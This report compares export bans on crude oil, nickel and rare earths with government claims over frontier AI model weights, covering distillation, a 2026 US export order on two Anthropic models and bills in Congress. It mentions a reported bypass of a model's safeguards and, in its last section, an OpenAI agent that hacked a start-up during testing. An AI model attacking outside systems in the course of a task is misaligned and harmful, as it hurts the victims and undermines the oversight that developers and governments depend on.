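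US crude exports grew from 465,000 barrels a day in 2015 to almost 3 million in 2019, and the number of countries buying rose from 10 to 43. In four of the five largest producing states, the price paid to producers rose by 4 to 9 per cent relative to international crude in the months after the repeal of the export ban. GAO calls these changes only "associated" with the repeal, because output and pipeline capacity were changing too.

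High prices can revive the idea of a ban. In September 2026, President Trump backed a ban on diesel exports as war in the Middle East pushed up fuel prices. Walker (2026), in *Trump backs ban on diesel exports*, reported that economists thought it might help Americans briefly but would probably raise prices worldwide. Blum (2026), in *Why Trump banning diesel exports would upset the U.S. oil sector*, expected refineries to slow down, eventually raising American prices for petrol and jet fuel as well as diesel. Arcand (2026), in *That's Gas*, reported that Trump dropped the plan ten days after endorsing it, following an agreement among the G7 countries.

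### Indonesian nickel

Indonesia has the world's largest reserves of nickel, a metal used in stainless steel and in many batteries. Its government wanted to develop domestic industry by exporting metal rather than ore. It banned ore exports in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and imposed it in full from January 2020, which meant that companies that wanted Indonesian ore had to process it in Indonesia.

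Companies, most of them Chinese, came to Indonesia to build smelters. In 2024 the country produced 2.3 million tonnes of nickel, or 59.7 per cent of the world's output, according to S&P Global (2025). According to the Indonesian government, nickel exports rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to about $30 billion in 2022. That increase overstates what Indonesia gained, because export value includes the cost of imported equipment and fuel and the profits of the smelters' foreign owners, and because nickel was unusually expensive in 2022.

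The smelters have also exposed their foreign owners to Vernon's obsolescing bargain, since the furnaces cannot leave Indonesia.

The European Union, whose steelmakers use nickel, challenged Indonesia's export ban and domestic processing requirement at the World Trade Organization (WTO). On 30 November 2022 a WTO panel upheld all the EU's claims, finding that both measures broke the general rule against export restrictions. WTO rules allow a country to restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage, but the panel found that this exemption did not apply (European Commission, *WTO panel rules against Indonesia's export limitations on raw materials*).

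Eight days later Indonesia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A panel's ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The EU repeatedly proposed a substitute form of arbitration that some WTO members have set up among themselves. Indonesia did not take up the offers, according to the EU diplomatic service (EEAS) in *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). Deputy minister Edi Pambudi said Jakarta accepted only mechanisms "within the WTO framework", as VCCI's *EU appeals WTO ruling in stainless steel case with Indonesia* reports. More than three years after the panel ruled in the EU's favour, there was still no binding decision.

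Since 2021 the EU has charged extra duties on Indonesian stainless steel, which it considers unfairly priced or subsidised. Indonesia challenged them, and a WTO panel rejected the largest anti-subsidy duty, of 21.4 per cent. In November 2025 the EU used the same manoeuvre, appealing the ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

The steel duties appear to have hurt Indonesia more than the nickel case did. Indonesia's stainless steel exports to the EU fell about 95 per cent, from 330,000 tonnes in 2021 to 17,100 tonnes in 2023, and partly recovered in 2024, according to *WTO rebukes EU on Indonesian stainless steel, but CBAM is coming*, an analysis by the metals information firm SMM. The analysis attributes the fall to the duties and import quotas. These measures protect European steelmakers from competition but do not get them any ore. The EU and Indonesia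 have completed the text of a trade agreement, which they expected to take effect in January 2027.

### Chinese rare earths

China's restrictions have mixed all three motives. In July 2010 it sharply cut its export quotas for rare earths, which let manufacturers in China buy the metals more cheaply than their foreign competitors. That September Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands, and rare earth shipments to Japan stalled for several weeks. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, but buyers still concluded that China could use their dependence against them.

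The United States, the EU and Japan challenged the quotas at the WTO in 2012. China argued that it was conserving a limited resource and protecting the environment. The judges rejected this defence in 2014, largely because China had not placed comparable limits on its own industry's consumption. The Appellate Body still functioned then, so the ruling was final, and China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015.

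Buyers had begun reducing their dependence on China before the verdict. Japan financed Lynas, an Australian mining company, and Japanese manufacturers found ways to use less of the scarcest metals. An American company, Molycorp, revived a mine in California, but prices collapsed after the 2011 peak and it went bankrupt in 2015. Its failure suggests that a mine that is profitable because of a ban may stop being profitable when the ban ends. China still refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

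The current controls began in April 2025, when China started to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths. In October it announced much wider controls, which covered even goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States has long applied this kind of rule to semiconductors. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also extended a suspension of export controls on some other strategic metals, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

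| Chinese measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing of April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| Expansion of October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, some battery and graphite materials, foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| 2024 ban on sales to the United States | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
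| 2024 ban on sales to American military users | Goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |

China has kept the ban on military users in place throughout the trade talks, which suggests a security motive. The broader measures look more like leverage, since China has paused and extended them as the negotiations went on. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times, a state newspaper, that the latest pause showed "continued goodwill and flexibility", though he also said that the controls mainly served national security and international stability. The April licences could serve either purpose, since licensing lets officials refuse an arms maker or slow down deliveries to any country they are arguing with.

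Washington has responded by funding an alternative supplier. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which now owns Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee protects MP Materials from the kind of price collapse that ruined Molycorp.

### When bans hold

The rare earth and nickel bans gave China and Indonesia power over buyers, but the crude oil ban did not do the same for the United States. The clearest difference is how concentrated supply was. China dominates rare earth refining and Indonesia mines most of the world's nickel, so their customers had to negotiate, invest or go without. American crude was a small share of the supply available to foreign buyers, and when the ban finally began to matter, it mainly lowered the price that American producers received.

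Even a dominant supplier keeps its power only while buyers are slow to find substitutes. The Arab oil embargoes of 1967 and 1973 had different results partly because the United States lost its spare production capacity in between. A rare earth refinery takes years to build, and investors must also expect prices to stay high for years afterwards. China's short suspensions may therefore be quite effective, because they maintain the threat without creating a shortage that competitors can rely on when they invest. They could also backfire, since governments that feel threatened may subsidise mines that private investors would not fund.

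A ban also has to cover something that officials can stop at the border. Customs officers can inspect an ore carrier much more easily than they can detect a few grams of Chinese dysprosium in a motor built abroad. The American ban covered crude but not diesel, which undercut its aim of keeping oil at home. Indonesia deliberately allowed exports of processed metal, because it wanted companies to sell that instead of ore. A ban on exporting AI models would probably be harder to enforce, and its scope would probably be harder to define.

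Domestic politics also affects whether export bans last. The United States was able to repeal its ban when oil producers had a great deal to gain and Congress could compensate the refiners and shipowners. Indonesia's ban created smelters that depend on cheap local ore, and their owners now have a strong interest in keeping the ban. International law has been a weaker constraint since 2019. China gave up its quotas after losing at the WTO. When Indonesia lost there, it could appeal to a WTO court that had no judges to hear the case.

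## What the theories predict for model weights

Vernon's obsolescing bargain describes oil companies well, but an AI developer is more like a manufacturer whose product keeps changing. The best evidence on how governments bargain with such firms is about forty years old. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries to see whether Vernon's pattern held outside oil and mining.

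### Why factories kept their bargains

Kobrin started with 203 large American companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad. He removed oil and mining firms, conglomerates, and firms in industries that mainly export, such as aircraft. Of the rest, he surveyed by post the 139 that appeared to have factories in developing countries.

Kobrin measured the outcome of each bargain by the American parent's share of the subsidiary. Many host governments wanted local partners, so a parent that kept full ownership had presumably bargained well. But ownership cannot exceed 100 per cent, however strong the parent's position, so Kobrin used a Tobit model, a type of regression for outcomes with a ceiling. He compared the problem to forecasting demand for a stadium that often sells out, where ticket sales leave out the people who wanted to come but could not get a seat.

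Kobrin found that bargaining power helped explain ownership, but he did not find the steady shift of power towards host states that researchers had found in oil and copper. Host states could gain power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to a global production network. Where technology kept changing, the bargain would obsolesce "very slowly", and the company might even gain power.

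The location of research helps explain this. According to figures Kobrin cites, American parent companies spent about $37.6 billion on research and development at home in 1982, while their subsidiaries in developing countries spent $260 million. A host government could take over a factory, but the people designing its next product worked in another country. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, also found that a company's level of technology affected how much of its subsidiary it kept. Even oil companies regained some bargaining power when drilling moved into deep water.

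Kobrin compared subsidiaries with one another instead of following each one over time, so his conclusions about change come from differences between industries. Mexico and Brazil supply a third of the observations, although his main results held when he allowed for that.

The bigger difficulty is that Kobrin studied host states. A host state that seized an American developer's data centre would get the chips and perhaps a copy of the weights, but not the next model, which fits his results. The United States is the developer's home state, and most of the research happens within its reach. Its main problem would be that the researchers could resign.

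### An oil field and a weights file

| Feature | Oil field | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fixed | Can move over a network or in a briefcase |
| Copying | Impossible | Nearly free, and the owner keeps the original |
| Lifespan | Decades | Months at the frontier |
| Staff and equipment | Engineers and wells, which a state can take over or replace | Scarce researchers, and growing amounts of computing power for each successor |
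| Rent | Often large, and visible in the world price | Uncertain, because research absorbs much of the income |
| Military use | Fuel, which an army can buy from many sellers | Direct uses such as cyber operations |
| Suppliers | Many countries | A few American firms, with Chinese firms months behind |

For a government considering ownership, the biggest difference between model weights and oil is that weights have a short lifespan. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, while Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A government that seized the world's best model could therefore expect a similarly capable one to be available for anyone to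 download four months later.

Average scores hide some variation, and developers choose which tests to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's own results put Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests. An older model stays useful for work it already does well, but its owner quickly loses the advantage over people who do not have the weights.

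To keep that advantage, the state would need to build new models, which takes far more than the hardware needed to run the old one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that developers spend most of their computing budget on experiments rather than final training runs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Much of what developers know about which experiments to run is also unwritten. For this reason, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier developer, calls a model obtained by government pressure a "depreciating asset" in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*.

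Rent is also harder to measure for model weights than for oil, which has a public price per barrel. A developer may charge far more for using a model than it costs to run, then spend the difference on the next model. In April 2026 Epoch AI gave research costs as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable. There may be no rent to take if research counts as a cost of staying in business. A government that regards research as optional would see a very large rent, but taxing it would delay the next model. Russia and Shell's partners had a similar dispute over costs at Sakhalin-2.

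### Distillation

A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still lose some of what makes them valuable. In distillation, a rival sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They then trained a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba on 10,750 examples in two languages, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) recounts.

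A rival can also use the stronger model to clean training data for its own model or to grade that model's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, points out that none of this requires the weights, so a developer's defences against theft do not prevent it.

Training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs produces an imperfect copy. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Of the smaller models trained on its outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent, according to Epoch AI.

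Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that these campaigns form "the core" of the companies' AI strategy.

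The advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. The methods included fraudulent accounts and "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, saying the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying that Beijing ordered them. The agencies also suggested that American developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would mean that innocent customers under suspicion get worse answers without knowing it.

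China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called the allegations baseless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It offered talks but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In July, the ministry had responded to accusations about Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. There it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, and also called the practice widespread in both countries.

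In its September reply, China accused the United States of letting a few companies monopolise "global AI resources that should be openly and fairly accessible". This reverses oil producers' old argument that a resource belonged to the country that had it, since China was claiming access to something made elsewhere. Five weeks later China proposed export controls on its own AI technologies, exempting those already public through open-source releases.

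Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert examined Anthropic's earlier accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek made only about 150,000 of those exchanges, which Lambert thought too few to matter. He estimated that the other two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. But he doubted that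 distillation was crucial, because the best models also need reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and a rival has to generate those trials with its own model and computing power. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks that people have exaggerated the effect of distillation.

CNAS argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for well-run companies to invest so much in distillation if it did not help. Their investment is good evidence that distillation helps, but not that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. To measure its effect directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders do not have the data.

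Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but probably cannot make up for having ten times less. This seems the most plausible reading of the public evidence, and it does not support the advisory's strongest claim. But a reduction of that size is enough to worry a government relying on chip controls to preserve its lead.

A ban on exporting weights would not prevent distillation, which requires only access to a model's outputs. To prevent it, a government would have to restrict access to the models too, which would also hurt the developer's paying customers. Lambert expects distillation to be far harder to stop than shipments of chips.

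### Seizing or taxing: a worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an oil field yields 100 a year for 20 years. A state that seized it and ran it at 60 per cent efficiency would get 60 a year, or 1,200 in total. A state that left the company in place and taxed the yield at 30 per cent would get 30 a year, or 600 in total.

Suppose a model also yields 100 in its first year, but its value halves each year as better ones appear. If the state seizes it and the developer stops producing successors, the state gets 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, or about 200 in total. If the state leaves the developer alone, new models keep the yield at 100 a year, and the same 30 per cent tax brings in 600.

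| What the state does | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Seizes the oil field and runs it at 60% efficiency | 1,200 |
| Taxes the oil company at 30% | 600 |
| Seizes the model, with no successors | About 200 |
| Taxes the working developer at 30% | 600 |
| Seizes the developer, the staff stay, and it runs at 60% efficiency | 1,200 |

If the staff stay and keep making competitive models, the developer is as attractive to seize as the oil field. But if the seized developer starts at 60 per cent efficiency and then slips behind its rivals, the state does better than under the tax only if the yield falls by less than about 8 per cent a year.

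In the example, the tax also takes until the seventh year to bring in more than seizure. After three years, the seized model has brought in 175 and the tax 90. A government that expects to lose the next election, or is fighting a war, might still choose seizure. Guriev and colleagues found that governments face the same temptation with oil, where the lasting cost of a seizure falls largely on later years.

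Unlike oil, model weights can be copied, so a state can demand a copy for its own use and let the developer keep operating. The copy takes nothing away from other customers. Los Alamos, for example, has the o3 weights on its own computer, and OpenAI still owns the model. A state that can get a copy this way has much less reason to buy or seize the company.

### Four predictions

The oil and mineral record suggests four predictions about frontier models. Each includes a result that would count against it.

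1. Full state ownership of a frontier developer will be rare outside war or emergency. Minority stakes and demands for copies are compatible with this. A peacetime takeover would count against it, and several would refute it. Governments can declare emergencies very easily, so the exception should cover only an armed conflict, an attack or a serious accident, and not a decree issued to justify the takeover.

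2. Windfall claims will increase as profits become visible. Mahdavi argues that a leader who sees a company keeping much more than the state does will treat the difference as the cost of leaving it in private hands. Special taxes and demands for free shares should therefore become more common after developers report large profits. The prediction fails if such claims are just as common while developers are losing money, or if years of high profits produce none. A claim based only on a company's high share price would be an ambiguous case, because investors may be paying for profits that never arrive.

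3. Transfer bans will come early and often, usually before ownership or windfall claims. A ban needs no new managers, and the state does not have to compensate anyone for property or keep researchers from leaving. There is also a reason to hurry, because nobody can recall a weights file once it has spread. But buyers can switch to a model that is only a few months behind, so governments will probably revise or withdraw many of these bans. The prediction fails if home states let several generations of frontier models go abroad without restrictions, or if they usually seek shares or special taxes first.

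4. Claims will spread from state to state by imitation. In *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, Kobrin (1985) argued that governments learned from one another about the balance of power. After the embargoes on Mexico and Iran, governments held back until the North African takeovers of 1971 showed that such punishment no longer worked. If the same is true of AI, a claim that succeeds should be followed by similar ones elsewhere within a year or two, while a costly failure should put other governments off. The prediction fails if the timing of claims has nothing to do with what happened to earlier ones.

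The American order of June 2026 and the Chinese draft of October fit the third prediction, but they are weak evidence for that prediction because they also prompted the comparison with oil. Later bans would be a better test. Imitation will also be hard to distinguish from retaliation while most leading developers are in two rival countries. A retaliating state should aim its rule at the country that acted first, while an imitating state may apply a similar rule to everyone.

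### What if military value matters more?

In all four predictions, a model is mainly a source of income. But a defence ministry may want to use the model or keep it from an enemy, even at a financial loss. This is the most serious objection to reasoning from oil.

There is some evidence that frontier models have military value. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). CNAS warns that Chinese models with the cyber skills of the best American ones would make intrusions into American infrastructure faster and harder to detect. Armed forces often value reliability more than having the newest model, but jhallard argues that small advantages build up quickly in cyberwarfare, so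 being slightly behind matters there.

If military value comes first, governments should tighten control when a model becomes dangerous, whether or not it makes money. They might take over a developer in peacetime. Their bans should target rivals and their armed forces, make exceptions for allies, and last even when the developer is losing a lot of revenue. Countries without a serious military rival would have little reason to copy them.

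In the worked example, suppose the model's first year is worth 1,000 to the armed forces instead of 100. Seizing it would then yield about 2,000 in military value, far more than the 600 from the tax. But the state could also buy a copy, let the developer keep operating, and still collect the tax. Seizure gains the state more than this only if the developer refuses to supply the model on acceptable terms, or if the state wants to keep the model from everyone else. A transfer ban can keep it from foreigners, but not from other users at home.

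Like a finance ministry, an army that wants next year's model needs the researchers to stay. Military value therefore makes contracts and transfer bans more likely immediately, and full ownership more likely if those fail. War could change this, because researchers might be more willing to work for the state or less free to leave.

The most informative case would be a developer that loses money while its models become dangerous. The government should have little interest in owning it under the economic account, but the military account predicts that this is when a takeover becomes most likely. The opposite case would be a very profitable developer whose models have little military use. The economic account predicts demands for a share of its profits, while the military account gives the government no particular reason to intervene.

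## The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States introduced its first export control on model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The control applied to copies of the weights but not to API access. In its June 2026 order against Anthropic, the government also restricted access, under regulations it had never before interpreted as covering access.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

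The Commerce Department published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. Faegre Drinker, another law firm, says the controls would have covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would reach that total in about four months.

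The *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required exporters to get a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in a list of favoured countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, also used the rule to claim authority over closed weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips. China later made a similar claim over foreign goods containing its rare earths.

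The rule did not control open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. Its conditions for overseas data centres also exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer might therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but could post the same file online for everyone. It would be odd for an oil exporter to ban sales but allow unlimited gifts. The usual justification, that nobody can contain weights after publication, explains only why BIS did not pursue files already online. BIS presumably let developers publish new ones because it expected them to keep their best weights secret for commercial reasons.

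BIS also told data centre operators that API access was "not prohibited", and would be prohibited only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. BIS was concerned that someone might extract the weights through an interface. If an interface could transmit the whole weight file within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, closely reviewed API. For a file the size of Kimi K3's, this rule covers any interface that can send about 100 kilobytes a second or more.

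On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told officials not to enforce the rule.

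Commerce did not repeal the rule. It told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO accepted this but decided that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. By mid-2026, BIS had still not formally rescinded the original, according to Miller & Chevalier.

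The Diffusion Rule is mixed evidence for the prediction that home states will restrict transfers early and often. The ban came early, but for the next thirteen months Commerce enforced no export control aimed at weights, while American developers released several new frontier models.

### June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation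 and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The president also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing" requirement for releasing new models. Ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on two of them. The two measures do not strictly conflict, because the clause limits only what the executive order authorises, and Commerce could still use its powers under other laws.

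Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026) reports that he required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He made no exception for allied countries. Someone had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

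Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking passports would not have been enough, because the export regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign. The order allowed an Indian engineer with a green card to use Fable 5, but not a colleague on a temporary work visa. Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of a very large number of people, including those who used Fable 5 through other companies' products.

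Anthropic objected the same evening. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It also argued that the standard Commerce had applied to Fable 5 would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every developer.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same capability, what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement, and whether other developers would receive similar letters. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June.

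Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June, but Fable 5 stayed offline. His second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

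On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed American organisations, including their foreign staff |
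| 1 July | The general public | The listed organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

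Anthropic also announced four commitments, which it described as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- It would give designated officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It would notify the government quickly of significant ways around its safeguards and of patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
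- It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic did not describe these as conditions of the withdrawal, though their timing suggests they helped bring it about. They give the government information and influence, but no shares or claim on profits. Only the computing power has an obvious cash value, and it is for testing and research.

### How Commerce applied export law

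Export controls usually start from a public list of controlled items that companies can check. With an "is-informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, and the requirement applies immediately. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing a wider public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned specific customers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

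According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

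Neither ground fits the order well. The military intelligence provision names particular countries, so it is an awkward basis for excluding a hospital in France. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities give some factual support to the finding of risk, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this ground unprecedented. On the emerging technology provision, the four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process they believed the Act required. According to S&P Global, Kessler told a House committee in July that other departments had conducted no review and that is-informed letters did not need one. His answer does not settle what the Act requires before Commerce designates an emerging technology.

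Commerce also had to treat the model as something it could control under the export regulations. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A missile design qualifies because someone needs it to build the missile. Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required to develop, produce or use.

Export controls cover access to a model only if the model is controlled technology and giving someone access counts as an export. For users abroad, Commerce had to show that the technology left the country. For foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the doctrine of deemed exports, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip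 design to a colleague from Brazil who is on a temporary visa, the law treats the design as exported to Brazil.

This works reasonably well for weights. A foreign employee of Anthropic who handles them probably receives controlled technology, if the model is controlled at all. But an ordinary user never sees the model's weights, design or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

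In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely, so long as it does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology was not a release. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict API access either.

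Commerce's best reply is probably that access does transfer some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. But the deemed export rule covers only source code, which programmers write and read, and not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from object code. The essay in Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release of technology, the possibility of distillation should not make model access one. The distillation argument would also apply to every good model with an API, so it does not explain why Commerce restricted only these two.

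In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) also considers the theory that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer might, for example, contain information necessary to develop software for a cyberattack. The user plainly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the difficulty over release. But Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole, including harmless answers such as those about cooking. Commerce could justify so broad a ban only if the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were.

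Commerce chose a plausible legal route from several poor options. Enforcing the Diffusion Rule would not have helped, because the rule covered weights, which had never left Anthropic's control, and allowed the API access that Commerce wanted to stop. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, including services to Russia, but it protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

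### The lawsuit and the bills in Congress

Legion LegalTech had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued mainly that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Commerce withdrew the order a week after the company sued, which left little for a judge to cancel. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, and the case may well end without the court deciding whether access is an export.

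Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Its sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips through the cloud. They acknowledged that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

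Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that BIS lacked the power it used in June. The bill is some evidence of this, but Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress on 30 July. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before new members take their seats in January 2027.

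A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give officials the power to shut down dangerous models directly. Democrat Ted Lieu, who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, introduced it in July with Republican Nathaniel Moran after an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Under such a law, officials worried about a model's safety would not need to present their concern as an export issue.

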